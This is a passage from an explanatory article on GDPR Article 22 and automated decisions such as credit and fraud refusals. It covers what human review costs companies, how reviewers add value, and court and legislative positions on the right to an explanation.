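The employee who confirmed a refusal every 36 seconds would probably fail all three tests. But in the UK, the bank might be able to keep refusing applicants automatically if it told applicants it was doing so and gave those who objected a proper review.

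### Objections from business

Proper review takes a lot of staff time, especially for something as small as a €10 phone contract. If a company refuses 10,000 applicants a year and spends 20 minutes reviewing each refusal, it needs about 3,300 hours. A company that can rely on one of the exceptions does not have to review every refusal in advance. If 3% of those applicants contest the result, reviewing their cases takes 100 hours. But it is hard to know whether an exception applies, particularly when a company could have used a person and must argue that automation was necessary for the contract. The Commission's proposal would settle that point in companies' favour. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains that the Council is retreating from simplification.

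Reviewers can also make decisions worse, as most of the judges who overrode a bail algorithm did. But Article 22 doesn't require reviewers to disagree with the model. The officer in the loan example improved on the model by finding a wrong entry and a future rent increase, facts the applicant could supply. A bank can train its officers to look for such facts by checking the model's reasons against the file, and to leave the score otherwise unchanged.

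Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would help people evade them. This concern is stronger for fraud than for credit. A borrower who learns that lower debts would raise the score can pay some off, which makes the loan safer. But if drivers learn that the software flags detours of more than 3 kilometres, they can avoid detection by taking slightly shorter ones. The company could instead tell a driver which trips looked suspicious and why, without giving the exact limit, so that the driver could respond, for example by explaining that a road was closed.

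Another criticism is that the law protects people too little when an employee is involved in the decision. The Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision made by a person, and prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which had granted an explanation in such a case. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a bank whose employees genuinely review applications may owe a rejected applicant less explanation than a bank that automates the refusal. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would narrow this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, even when a person made the decision.
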